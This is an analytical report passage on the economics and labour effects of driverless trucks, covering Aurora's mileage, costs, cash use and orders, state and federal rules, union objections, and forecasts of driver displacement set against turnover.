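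Twice the average yearly mileage would be about 172,000 miles. Rallies' *Aurora Innovation Hits 250K Incident-Free Miles* (2026) puts Aurora's goal at more than 250,000 miles a year. At 50 miles an hour, 172,000 miles would take 9.4 hours of driving a day and 250,000 would take 13.7, compared with 4.7 for the average truck now. The average truck drives far less than the law allows because it waits at docks and sits idle when freight is short, and removing the driver does not solve either problem. A carrier that doubles a truck's mileage must also find twice as much freight for it.

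Extra miles save carriers less money than the increase in mileage might suggest. Carriers spend 28.3 cents a mile on buying or leasing a truck, so doubling its annual miles could save at most 14 cents a mile. They would save that much only if the truck lasted as many years, but a truck that covers twice the distance each year wears out sooner. Carriers would still save on interest, and on equipment that becomes outdated before it wears out.

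Speed may be worth more to customers than the saving on equipment. In the *AUR Q4 2025 Earnings Call*, Aurora highlighted its 1,000-mile route from Fort Worth to Phoenix. The driving takes about 18 hours, and a solo driver also has to rest for 10 hours. Two drivers taking turns can match the automated truck's time, but the carrier has to employ both.

Automated trucks could instead drive more slowly to save fuel, as Jungblut and colleagues suggest. In a presentation to California officials, Aurora (2026) claimed that more efficient operation could cut fuel use by up to 32 percent. A cut that large would save about 15 cents a mile, more than the automated truck's whole advantage in the example above. But a slower truck covers fewer miles in a day, so it cannot get the full benefit of both lower fuel use and more daily miles.

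### Losses and cash

Aurora lost $270 million in the second quarter of 2026, up from $201 million a year earlier, according to Transport Topics. It lost $135 for every dollar of revenue. The ratio is this high because the business is at an early stage and most of the money went into research and development, so it doesn't indicate how much a truck costs to run.

Aurora expects to end 2026 with haulage revenue at a yearly rate of about $80 million from 200 trucks, or $400,000 per truck. To earn that at $2 a mile, each truck would have to cover 200,000 miles a year. Aurora also expects to use $190 million to $220 million in cash each quarter in 2026, or roughly $820 million for the year.

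A subscription truck brings in less revenue, although Aurora does not have to buy, fuel or insure it. At 200,000 miles a year, it would pay Aurora:

200,000 × $0.85 = $170,000.

Bringing in $820 million would take about 4,800 such trucks, even if supporting them cost nothing. FleetOwner reported in October that Aurora expected 2027 revenue to be 150 percent higher than in late 2026. If that increase is from the $80 million yearly rate, 2027 revenue would be about $200 million, still far less than the company spends.

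Aurora had nearly $1.2 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June 2026, enough for about six quarters at its expected rate of spending. It aims to start generating more cash than it uses in 2028, according to Quartr's *Aurora Innovation (AUR) Q2 2026 earnings summary* (2026). It will therefore probably have to raise more money first, as it did in the second quarter by selling $215 million in new shares. A carrier that builds its schedules around Aurora's software also depends on investors continuing to fund the company until then.

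### Orders and plans

Many of the large truck orders in the news, including Hirschbach's for 500, are not yet firm purchases. Aurora described Hirschbach's "intent to own and operate" the trucks. The two companies have signed a memorandum of understanding that could become a definitive agreement, according to MarketBeat's *Aurora Innovation Q1 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026). Until they sign one, Hirschbach can probably buy fewer trucks, or none, at little cost.

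In October 2026, *Ера далекобійників минає*, on the Ukrainian site Auto24, reported that Charger Logistics planned to buy up to 500 trucks with Aurora's system. That figure is a maximum, so Charger could buy fewer. Guthrie described DTL Transport's deal with Kodiak, announced the same month, as an order. Atlas's commitment to 100 Kodiak trucks is stronger evidence of demand, because Atlas was already using some of them when it made the commitment.

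Aurora also says that customers have reserved all the capacity of the 200 trucks it expects to have by the end of 2026. These customers are buying haulage, so they risk much less than a carrier that buys trucks. Trucking Dive reported that they intend to switch to the subscription in 2027. Whether they switch will be a better test of the economics, because they would then have to pay for the trucks and keep them busy.

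Carriers still have few self-driving trucks to choose from. PACCAR, which makes Kenworth and Peterbilt trucks, said in July that it had no plans yet to remove drivers from its automated trucks. Volvo plans to start driverless operation with factory-built trucks in the first quarter of 2027. The consultancy McKinsey projects that 13 percent of heavy trucks on US roads will drive themselves by 2035, according to TribLive. If there were two million heavy trucks, 13 percent would be 260,000. Roush aims to convert 1,000 trucks a year, so the forecast depends on manufacturers building automated trucks in large numbers on their assembly lines.

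### State rules

Federal agencies regulate vehicle safety and interstate carriers, while states decide whether vehicles may use their roads without a driver. A driverless truck that crosses a state line therefore has to meet both states' rules.

Texas has allowed driverless vehicles since 2017 and bars its cities from making their own rules for them. A 2025 law, Senate Bill 2807, now requires companies to get authorization from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles before operating them commercially. A company must certify, among other things, that its vehicles can obey traffic law, record data and enter a state of minimal risk if the system fails. It must also tell police and firefighters how to deal with the vehicles. The department can restrict or withdraw the authorization if a vehicle endangers the public, but the law relies mainly on the company's own statements and does not require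 a state driving test.

California banned tests of autonomous vehicles weighing more than 10,000 pounds until April 28, 2026, though robotaxis were already carrying passengers there. Aurora told analysts in July that the state had joined the majority that permit driverless trucks. The new rules offer a path to driverless operation, but the first permits, issued to Aurora and Kodiak in August, cover only testing. Popa reported that a safety driver must stay behind the wheel. The companies also may not test the trucks on roads with speed limits of 25 miles an hour or less, except on a direct route between destinations, which could include a slow street leading to a warehouse.

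Teamsters California sued in Alameda County on August 5, days before the state issued the permits, and asked the court to repeal the rules. The union argues that the Department of Motor Vehicles avoided its duty to study and publish the economic effects of driverless heavy trucks, and did not properly weigh the danger to other road users. Because these objections are mostly procedural, the court could rule for the union without deciding whether the trucks are safe. The department could then do the missing analysis and adopt similar rules, so a win for the union might only delay driverless trucks in California.

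### Warning triangles and the federal bill

A federal rule written for human drivers has caused one of the industry's longest disputes, because a truck with no one aboard cannot comply with it. When a truck stops on a highway or its shoulder for anything other than ordinary traffic, the driver has 10 minutes to put out three warning devices, usually reflective triangles. On a divided highway, they go about 10, 100 and 200 feet behind the truck.

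In 2023, Aurora and Waymo asked the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration to let them use flashing beacons on the cab instead of warning triangles. The agency refused in December 2024, saying the companies had not shown that beacons would be at least as safe, and Aurora sued. In October 2025, the agency granted a temporary waiver. Beacons start working as soon as the truck stops, and nobody has to walk along the highway to set up triangles. But triangles can warn drivers earlier where a hill or curve hides the truck. Trials that measure how soon approaching drivers slow down or change lanes could show which works better in each setting.

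The BUILD America 250 Act, a bill to renew federal transportation programs, would explicitly allow the beacons and replace differing state laws on autonomous trucks with a national framework. The House transportation committee approved the bill 62 to 2 in May 2026, but the full House and the Senate must still pass it. A national framework would help long-distance service most, since a single state that requires a driver can rule out an otherwise profitable route.

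### Unions, owner-operators and developers

The Teamsters want a trained person in every heavy truck. In 2023 and 2024, they backed California bills that would have required one, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed both. The union argues that a loaded truck can kill many people if its software fails, so the public should not have to rely on a company's assurances. TribLive reports similar worries among critics, including hacking and sudden severe weather. The union also has jobs to protect, because many of its members drive for parcel and less-than-truckload companies, whose trips between terminals are well suited to automation and pay better than most long-haul work.

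The Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association, which represents small truckers, has called for developers to have to publish safety data instead of sharing it voluntarily. Its members could lose income without anyone dismissing them. If competition from automated trucks lowered freight rates by 12.8 cents a mile, the full cost advantage in the warehouse-to-warehouse example, a trucker driving the average yearly distance would lose:

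85,991 × $0.128 = about $11,000 a year.

Owner-operators cannot respond to automation by cutting the driver's wages, because those wages are their own income. If they bought an automated truck, they would manage a single truck instead of driving it, and they would still need customers who could load and unload it without them.

Developers reply that human drivers are the greater danger. In its California presentation, Aurora estimated that self-driving freight could bring $9.4 billion a year in safety benefits by 2035. It also described a July 2026 crash in Fort Worth in which a car ran a red light and hit one of its trucks. An experienced employee was driving, with the automated system switched off. According to Aurora's simulation, the system had detected the car almost six seconds before the impact and would have slowed down in time. This is plausible, since a computer can watch every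 approach to an intersection at once, but Aurora chose the case and ran the simulation itself. One avoidable crash also does not show how often the software would cause crashes that a person would avoid. The $9.4 billion estimate assumes that automated trucks will crash less, and 440,000 miles are too few to establish that.

Kodiak's Don Burnette called California's new rules "a major unlock for freight innovation" (Lockridge, 2026, *Autonomous Truck Testing Moves Ahead in California as Teamsters Challenge Rules*). The Teamsters argue in their lawsuit that the state never properly studied how that innovation would hurt workers.

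Aurora argues that trucking needs 1.2 million more drivers over the next decade, that its technology can provide a stable supply, and that work in the autonomous vehicle industry pays well. These points don't address the Teamsters' concern about existing drivers, who may lack the skills for the new jobs or live far from them. The labor-supply argument is strongest on routes like Fort Worth to El Paso, where carriers struggle to find drivers. But Aurora's subscribers save money by no longer paying a driver, so the $90 saving on the 600-mile trip arises only if the automated truck takes a load that a person would have driven. A carrier that uses the trucks only for freight it could not otherwise haul gains revenue but has no wages to cut.

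## Displacement: job-loss forecasts, turnover and the jobs replaced so far

In 2017, several forecasters warned that self-driving vehicles could eliminate millions of driving jobs. By early December 2026, Aurora's trucks had probably done the work of fewer than 50 full-time drivers. Much of the difference is because driverless trucks arrived later than many people expected and are still few. But the forecasters also counted different groups of drivers, and some ignored turnover. Many people leave truck driving every year, and carriers can automate their jobs without dismissing anybody.

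### Forecasts since 2017

The highest American figure, over 4 million driving jobs, covers far more than trucking. It comes from the Center for Global Policy Solutions' *Over 4 Million Jobs Could Be Lost in Rapid Transition to Autonomous* (2017), which forecasts the jobs that a rapid switch to fully autonomous vehicles could eliminate. Bus & Motorcoach News' *Self-driving vehicles could erase 4 million driver jobs* lists bus, taxi, chauffeur, delivery and heavy-truck drivers among the hardest hit.

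Economists at Goldman Sachs estimated in the same year that the United States could lose 25,000 driving jobs a month, or 300,000 a year, when adoption peaked. They started from about 4 million drivers, including 3.1 million truckers. The trucker figure must include delivery drivers, since employers had only 1.75 million heavy-truck drivers in 2017. The International Transport Forum, an intergovernmental body linked to the OECD, forecast in 2017 that up to 4.4 million trucking jobs in the United States and Europe could become redundant.

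Later studies allowed for slower change. In SAFE's *America's Workforce and the Self-Driving Future* (2018), former Bureau of Labor Statistics head Erica Groshen and colleagues estimated that automation could eliminate 1.3 to 2.3 million jobs over 30 years, or roughly 43,000 to 77,000 a year. They expected it to raise the unemployment rate by only about 0.1 percentage points. In *Macroeconomic Impacts of Automated Driving Systems in Long-Haul Trucking*, Waschik, Taylor and colleagues (2021) simulated the whole economy for the US Department of Transportation and found few or no layoffs.

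The most recent forecasts are about hiring. The nonprofit Bring Back the Trades estimates that there will be 241,000 truck driver openings by 2030 (Garner-Bunch, 2026, *Skilled trades study projects 241,000 truck driver openings by 2030*). The Bureau of Labor Statistics projects that the number of heavy-truck driving jobs will grow by 4 percent from 2024 to 2034.

| Forecast | Who is counted | Adoption assumed | Turnover or new jobs included? | Result |
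|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldman Sachs, 2017 | About 4 million US drivers | Peak of adoption | Not in the headline figure | Up to 25,000 jobs lost a month |
| Center for Global Policy Solutions, 2017 | US drivers of trucks, vans, buses and taxis | Rapid, with no fixed date | Not in the headline figure | Over 4 million jobs lost |
| International Transport Forum, 2017 | Truckers in the US and Europe | Widespread by 2030 | Fewer newcomers, in one estimate | Up to 4.4 million jobs redundant, over 2 million drivers displaced |
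| Groshen and colleagues, 2018 | US driving jobs of all kinds | Over 30 years | Effect on total unemployment | 1.3 to 2.3 million jobs lost |
| Waschik and colleagues, 2021 | About 528,000 US long-haul employees | Three paths over 30 years | Both | Layoffs on the fast path only, at most about 11,000 a year |
| Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2024–34 | 2.2 million US heavy-truck drivers | Technology advances about as fast as in the past | Both | 89,300 more jobs |
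| Bring Back the Trades, 2026 | US heavy-truck drivers | By 2030 | Counts openings | Over 241,000 openings |

The 4 million figure assumed a rapid transition to driverless vehicles, which did not happen. *Stick shift*, the paper behind the figure, cited companies whose most optimistic forecast put driverless vehicles in regular use in three to five years, between 2020 and 2022. Employers had about 300,000 more heavy-truck drivers in 2025 than in 2017, but this doesn't show what a rapid transition would have done to jobs. The 4 million figure is best read as a measure of how many people drove for a living.

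The International Transport Forum's highest scenario, in which 69 percent of trucking jobs would become redundant by 2030, will almost certainly prove wrong for the United States. That share of today's heavy-truck employees would be about 1.4 million people, while Aurora's target for the end of 2026 is 200 trucks.

The peak rate of job loss that Goldman Sachs forecast is still possible but very far off. Five months at that rate would eliminate about as many jobs as trucking lost in the whole freight slump. Eight years is too soon to judge Groshen's 30-year range.

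### Official projections

The Bureau of Labor Statistics has so far erred in the other direction. Burks and Monaco cite its projection that the country would gain 108,400 heavy-truck drivers between 2016 and 2026, including the self-employed. The actual gain by 2024 was:

2,235,100 − 1,871,700 = 363,400 drivers.

That is more than three times the projected increase, two years early, though changes in the Bureau's methods may explain some of it. *Employment growth in trucking expected to slow down* (Fisher, 2020) reported that the Bureau later cut its ten-year growth projection from 5 percent to 2 percent. Both projections look low beside the 18 percent growth in employees from 2017 to 2025.

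The newest set, in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment Projections* (2026), covers 2025 to 2035. The Bureau expects online shopping to help transportation and warehousing gain 207,300 jobs, or 3.1 percent. It expects jobs in transportation and material moving, a group of occupations that includes truckers and warehouse workers, to grow by 4.3 percent.

The Bureau projects that manufacturing will gain 72,100 jobs over the decade, fewer than it added in the year to October 2026. It expects production occupations to shrink by 0.4 percent, so factories would keep shifting slightly toward other staff. These figures don't show what would happen if driverless trucks or factory robots spread much faster than earlier machines did.

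The Bring Back the Trades figure of 241,000 openings is easy to misread. An opening may be a new job or one that someone has left, so an occupation can have many openings while it shrinks. The figure is close to the 237,600 openings for heavy-truck drivers that the Bureau of Labor Statistics expects in an average year. If 241,000 were the total for the whole period to 2030, it would imply far less hiring than the Bureau expects.

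### The Transportation Department's simulation

Waschik and colleagues studied whether cheaper trucking would benefit the economy and whether carriers would have to lay off drivers. They used a computable general equilibrium model, a set of equations in which industries, households and investors respond to prices. If trucking becomes cheaper, for example, factories ship more goods and shoppers have more money left for other things. They ran the model with and without automated long-haul trucks and compared the results over 30 years.

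They could not know how quickly carriers would buy the trucks, so they tried three adoption paths. Year 1 is the first year the technology is on sale.

| | Slow | Medium | Fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of new long-haul trucks that are automated after 10 years | 19% | 48% | 75% |
| Share of the long-haul fleet automated near the end of the 30 years | 72% | 77% | 81.4% |
| Layoffs of long-haul drivers | None | None | Five years, at most about 11,000 a year |

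Carriers replace only about a ninth of their long-haul trucks each year, so the automated share of the fleet grows more slowly than the automated share of purchases. On the fast path, 41 percent of the fleet is automated after ten years. The ceiling is 81.4 percent because some loads would still need a person, such as hazardous materials, valuable goods and freight crossing a border. Waschik and colleagues took that number from a McKinsey estimate for all heavy-truck driving, so it is only a rough guide to long-haul work.

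In for-hire trucking, they assumed that heavy-truck drivers earn 59.5 percent of total pay and that 51.5 percent of those drivers work long-haul. Once automation reaches its ceiling, the labor needed to move a given amount of freight falls by:

0.595 × 0.515 × 0.814 = 0.25, or 25 percent.

Cheaper freight then raises demand. By Year 30 for-hire trucking firms carry about 4 percent more than they would have without automation, so their need for labor is:

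0.75 × 1.04 = 0.78, or 22 percent lower.

Extra demand therefore restores only about one in eight of the lost jobs. Ordinary economic growth does more to protect drivers. The researchers assumed that truck mileage would grow by about 1.8 percent a year even without automation, or 20 percent over ten years.

Departures protect drivers most of all. Waschik and colleagues assumed that 10.5 percent of long-haul drivers leave the occupation each year. If *E* is the number of drivers that carriers need in year *t*, the number they have to hire is:

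hires = *E*(t) − *E*(t−1) + 0.105 × *E*(t−1)

Without automation, the number of drivers rises from 559,027 to 569,370 in Year 1. Carriers hire 69,041 people, 10,343 to fill new jobs and 58,698 to replace drivers who left. If automation reduces the number of drivers needed, carriers can at first hire fewer people. They have to lay drivers off only if the number needed falls by more than 10.5 percent in a year.

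This explains why layoffs on the fast path begin only after Year 9. Suppose automation eliminates 50,000 jobs a year. With 600,000 drivers, 63,000 leave each year, so carriers still need to hire 13,000. When 400,000 drivers remain, only 42,000 leave, so carriers have to lay off 8,000. Layoffs in the simulation peak in Year 11 at about 11,300, or 1.7 percent of the number of long-haul drivers there would have been without automation. Halving economic growth raises the peak only to 12,300.

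Waschik and colleagues argue that even these drivers could find local work, because about 133,500 short-haul truckers leave their jobs each year. That seems too optimistic, since other people also apply for those vacancies and the jobs may be in a different part of the country. However, the simulation leaves out any new local jobs at transfer hubs.

The low layoff estimate depends heavily on the turnover rate. After ten years on the fast path, about 400,000 long-haul drivers would remain. If they left at half the assumed rate, about 21,000 fewer would leave each year, and layoffs in the worst year would rise to roughly 32,000.

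Some of the cost assumptions also favor automation. The researchers assume that the equipment adds $100,000 to the price of a truck at first and $50,000 later. Over a million miles, $100,000 is 10 cents a mile, compared with the 85 cents that Aurora wants to charge. The researchers also took a McKinsey estimate that automation would cut a truck's total cost of ownership by 45 percent and applied it to capital costs alone. Total cost of ownership usually includes the driver's pay, so they may have counted part of the labor saving twice. If automated trucking saves less money than they assume, it will probably spread more slowly, but it will also increase freight less.

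The simulation could also understate job losses because Waschik and colleagues assumed that converting 10 percent of the fleet replaces about 10 percent of the driving. If a driverless truck runs twice as many miles as an ordinary one, the same number of purchases replaces drivers twice as fast.

Across the economy, employment is on average 26,400 jobs higher on the slow path and 35,100 higher on the fast one, and the average worker earns $203 to $267 more a year. But the researchers treated the country as a single labor market in which wages adjust until nearly everyone has work again, so a new job at an equipment maker in Ohio counts as a gain even if no trucker in Texas can take it.

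By 2026, truck automation had fallen behind the schedule in Taylor and Waschik's *Evaluating the impact of automation in long-haul trucking using USAGE-Hwy*, in which the fleet converts between 2021 and 2050. On that schedule, the fast scenario would have about 219,000 automated trucks in 2027. Even in the slow scenario, carriers buy about 16,000 in the tenth year, while Roush expects to convert 1,000 a year.

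In *Macroeconomic Impacts of Automated Long-Haul Trucking* (2025), a presentation to economists, one of the simulation's creators acknowledged that its picture of the technology was five to six years old. Some developments since then favored automation, such as the fall in the price of lidar for passenger cars from $75,000 in 2015 to as little as $500. But the presentation ended with the question of what the long freight recession would mean for automated trucking. If freight stagnates, carriers have fewer new jobs for drivers but also less money for new trucks.

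### Leaving a carrier and leaving the occupation

The American Trucking Associations reported yearly driver turnover of around 90 percent at large truckload carriers for much of the 2010s. This does not mean that nearly all their drivers quit trucking each year, or that carriers could automate as fast as they liked without layoffs.

A turnover rate is the number of departures divided by the number of jobs, and one job can have several departures in a year. For example, if a carrier has 100 drivers, 70 of them stay all year and the other 30 jobs each change hands three times, the carrier loses 90 drivers and has 90 percent turnover. Many of those 90 people go on to drive for a competitor, so they still need trucking jobs.

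The rate at which people leave the occupation is much lower. The Bureau of Labor Statistics defines openings as new jobs plus separations, meaning people who leave the labor force or move to a different occupation. For heavy-truck drivers from 2024 to 2034, subtracting the average of 8,930 new jobs a year gives:

237,600 − 8,930 = 228,670 separations a year.

Average employment over the decade is about 2.28 million, so the rate is 10.0 percent, close to the simulated rate. Burks and Monaco also found that truckers were slightly less likely to leave their occupation than some other blue-collar workers.

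Retirement accounts for only part of this. The Census Bureau reported in 2019 that the median trucker was 46, five years older than the median worker. If everyone retired at 65, the older half of the workforce would be gone in 19 years:

50 ÷ 19 = 2.6 percent a year.

Some drivers stop earlier because of illness or a failed medical exam, so the true figure is probably higher. But many of the others who leave must have found other work, which they can do only while other employers are hiring. In a recession, or if automation spread through warehouses and factories at the same time, drivers would stay in their jobs longer. A pace of automation that would cause no layoffs in a good year might then force carriers to lay people off.

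High turnover at a carrier can also keep displacement out of layoff counts. A truckload firm that loses 90 percent of its drivers a year could halve its workforce in months by not replacing them, without laying anyone off. The drivers who left would then find fewer vacancies at other firms. New drivers out of truck-driving school would probably be affected first, because many start in long-distance truckload work.

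### Is there a driver shortage?

Carriers have complained of a driver shortage since the late 1980s. The American Trucking Associations has published estimates of the shortage since 2005, and in 2021 put it at 80,000 drivers. Carriers say that too few people want to spend weeks away from home, and that many who do can't meet the license, medical exam and drug test requirements. If they are right, driverless trucks would mostly haul freight that carriers can't find drivers for.

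Burks and Monaco doubt that a shortage of truck drivers can last for decades. Economists usually speak of a labor shortage when employers want more workers than they can get at the current wage. Higher pay should then attract people from other jobs, unless something keeps them out. Burks and Monaco found signs of a tight market from 2003 to 2017, such as relatively strong wages and lower unemployment than in other blue-collar work, but also found that people moved into and out of truck driving as pay changed, as they do in other occupations. The complaints about a shortage came mainly from long-distance truckload carriers.

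Land Line's *New data shows a purge of truck drivers on the road* (2026), published by the owner-operators' association, describes a glut of drivers who entered the industry during the pandemic boom and then pushed down freight rates for nearly four years. Land Line's *Trucking jobs slide while the broader economy flashes warning signs* (2026) reports a net loss of 117,000 truck drivers since February 2023, but that number covers everyone on trucking payrolls, so the loss of drivers was smaller.

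Burks and Monaco explain the long-run pattern better. Carriers in one demanding segment can't keep enough drivers at the pay and conditions they offer, while the wider market swings between scarcity and surplus. By mid-2026 the market had swung toward scarcity. According to the Bureau of Transportation Statistics, 3.8 percent of transportation workers were unemployed in June, compared with 4.4 percent of all workers. An analyst quoted in FreightWaves' *Job growth in truck transportation remains muted* linked recruitment to further rises in freight rates, which suggests pay was a large part of the problem.

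New licensing rules have also cut the supply of drivers. In June 2025, the federal government began requiring inspectors to take drivers off the road if they failed an English test. In September, the Department of Transportation issued an emergency rule that barred most immigrants without permanent residence from getting or renewing a commercial license. The department estimated that about 194,000 of the 200,000 license holders in this group would eventually leave the freight market. A court suspended the rule in November, and the department issued a final version in February 2026.

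If the estimate is right, the rule will remove license holders equal in number to about 9 percent of heavy-truck employees, though some of them drive buses or are self-employed. These people lose their work because of a change in the law, so a carrier that then buys driverless trucks to fill the gap displaces nobody. But it may have less reason to hire drivers again if the rules are later relaxed. A shortage of drivers also raises wages, which makes automation more attractive.

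### What displaced drivers could earn

Heavy-truck drivers had a median income of $57,440 in 2024, compared with $49,500 for all workers. Most of the easier alternatives pay less, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics.

| Similar occupation | Median pay, 2024 | Difference from heavy-truck driving |
|---|---|---|
| Railroad workers | $75,680 | +32% |
| Water transportation workers | $66,490 | +16% |
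| Bus drivers | $48,370 | −16% |
| Material recording clerks | $46,120 | −20% |
| Delivery drivers and driver/sales workers | $42,770 | −26% |
| Hand laborers and material movers | $37,680 | −34% |

Railroads and shipping lines pay well but have far fewer jobs than trucking. Delivery work is easier to find, but a driver who moved from a tractor-trailer to a parcel van would lose about $14,700 a year at the median.

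Driving a heavy truck for another kind of employer is a better option for a long-haul driver who loses a job. Median pay was $59,570 in truck transportation, compared with $57,260 in wholesale trade, $54,860 in manufacturing and $54,170 in construction. A driver who switched would earn 4 to 9 percent less but would often be home at night. Those jobs might pay less if thousands of former long-haul drivers applied for them at once. Viscelli warned that port-style work at transfer hubs could pay much less.

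Yearly pay also overstates how well long-haul work pays per hour. Burks and Monaco note that most tractor-trailer drivers work far more than 40 hours a week, and that federal law does not entitle drivers in interstate transportation to overtime pay. A driver who moves to a 40-hour job that pays 20 percent less a year may earn as much per hour as before, but has less money for expenses such as a mortgage.

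Drivers in much of heavy trucking earn little extra for long service, so a driver who moves to another carrier may not lose much. Union linehaul drivers have more to lose, because few employers match their pay.

### From miles to jobs

Dividing driverless miles by the distance that one full-time long-haul driver covers in a year, here 100,000 miles, gives the number of driver-years that the trucks could replace. For Aurora's record up to June 2026, that is:

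440,000 ÷ 100,000 = 4.4 driver-years.

Aurora's trucks saved almost no labor, because the company paid someone to sit in the cab for nearly all of those miles. Kodiak's oilfield trucks had nobody aboard. Their first 5,200 hours, mostly on private roads, replaced about two years of one driver's work, assuming 2,500 working hours a year.

Aurora's trucks without observers, in service since July 22, have probably saved more labor. Suppose Roush's deliveries rose steadily from zero toward 20 a week at the end of December, and that every truck started work at once and drove at a rate of 200,000 miles a year. Over the first 19 weeks, an average of about 52 trucks would have been in service:

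52 × 200,000 × 19/52 = 3.8 million miles, or 38 driver-years.

This estimate is generous, since new trucks rarely start work on the day they arrive. Adding the 4.4 driver-years from before July, as if no observer had been aboard, raises the total to only about 42 driver-years.

The planned fleet of 200 trucks would do much more. At the 200,000 miles per truck that Aurora's revenue target implies, it would cover 40 million miles a year:

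40,000,000 ÷ 100,000 = 400 driver-years.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics counts 900,880 heavy-truck drivers in truck transportation, so the fleet would replace about 0.04 percent of them. About 630 people leave the occupation on an average day (228,670 a year), which is more than the fleet would replace in total.

Replacing 100,000 drivers would take 10 billion driverless miles a year, or 50,000 trucks each driving 200,000 miles. In the next table, one assumption changes at a time.

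| Assumption | Driver-years replaced by 200 trucks | Trucks needed to replace 100,000 drivers |
|---|---|---|
| 200,000 miles per truck, 100,000 per driver | 400 | 50,000 |
| Trucks reach Aurora's goal of 250,000 miles | 500 | 40,000 |
| Trucks average only 96,000 miles | 192 | 104,000 |
| A driver covers 85,991 miles, ATRI's average per truck | 465 | 43,000 |
| A driver covers 120,000 miles | 333 | 60,000 |
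| Local drivers take loads to and from hubs | 340 | 59,000 |
| An observer rides in every truck | 0 | No number would be enough |

The hub estimate uses the average Ryder load, where 311 driverless miles cut human driving from 442 miles to 89. If a local mile takes twice as long to drive as a highway mile, those 89 miles take as much labor as 178 highway miles. The labor saved is then 442 − 178 = 264 highway miles, or 85 percent of the driverless distance.

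Roush's planned 1,000 trucks a year would sustain a fleet of only 5,000, because a truck that lasts a million miles and drives 200,000 a year wears out in five years. That fleet would replace about 10,000 drivers. Keeping 50,000 trucks on the road would take 10,000 new ones a year, about 5 percent of the roughly 200,000 heavy tractors sold annually in the United States. Large manufacturers could supply that many from ordinary assembly lines if carriers wanted to buy them.

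Whether those 100,000 drivers would be laid off depends on how quickly self-driving trucks arrived. About 42,000 of the 400,000 long-haul drivers leave each year, a departure rate of 10.5 percent. Each self-driving truck replaces two drivers, so if freight stayed level, carriers could add 21,000 a year before job losses exceeded departures. If the departure rate fell to 5 percent in a recession, the limit would be 10,000 trucks a year.

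Layoffs could start much sooner in some places. Aurora's routes run through a few Sun Belt cities, while the 42,000 departures are spread across the country. A carrier that ran 100 driverless trucks between Dallas and Houston would replace about 200 drivers on that route. It could offer them other work only if it had enough vacancies near their homes.
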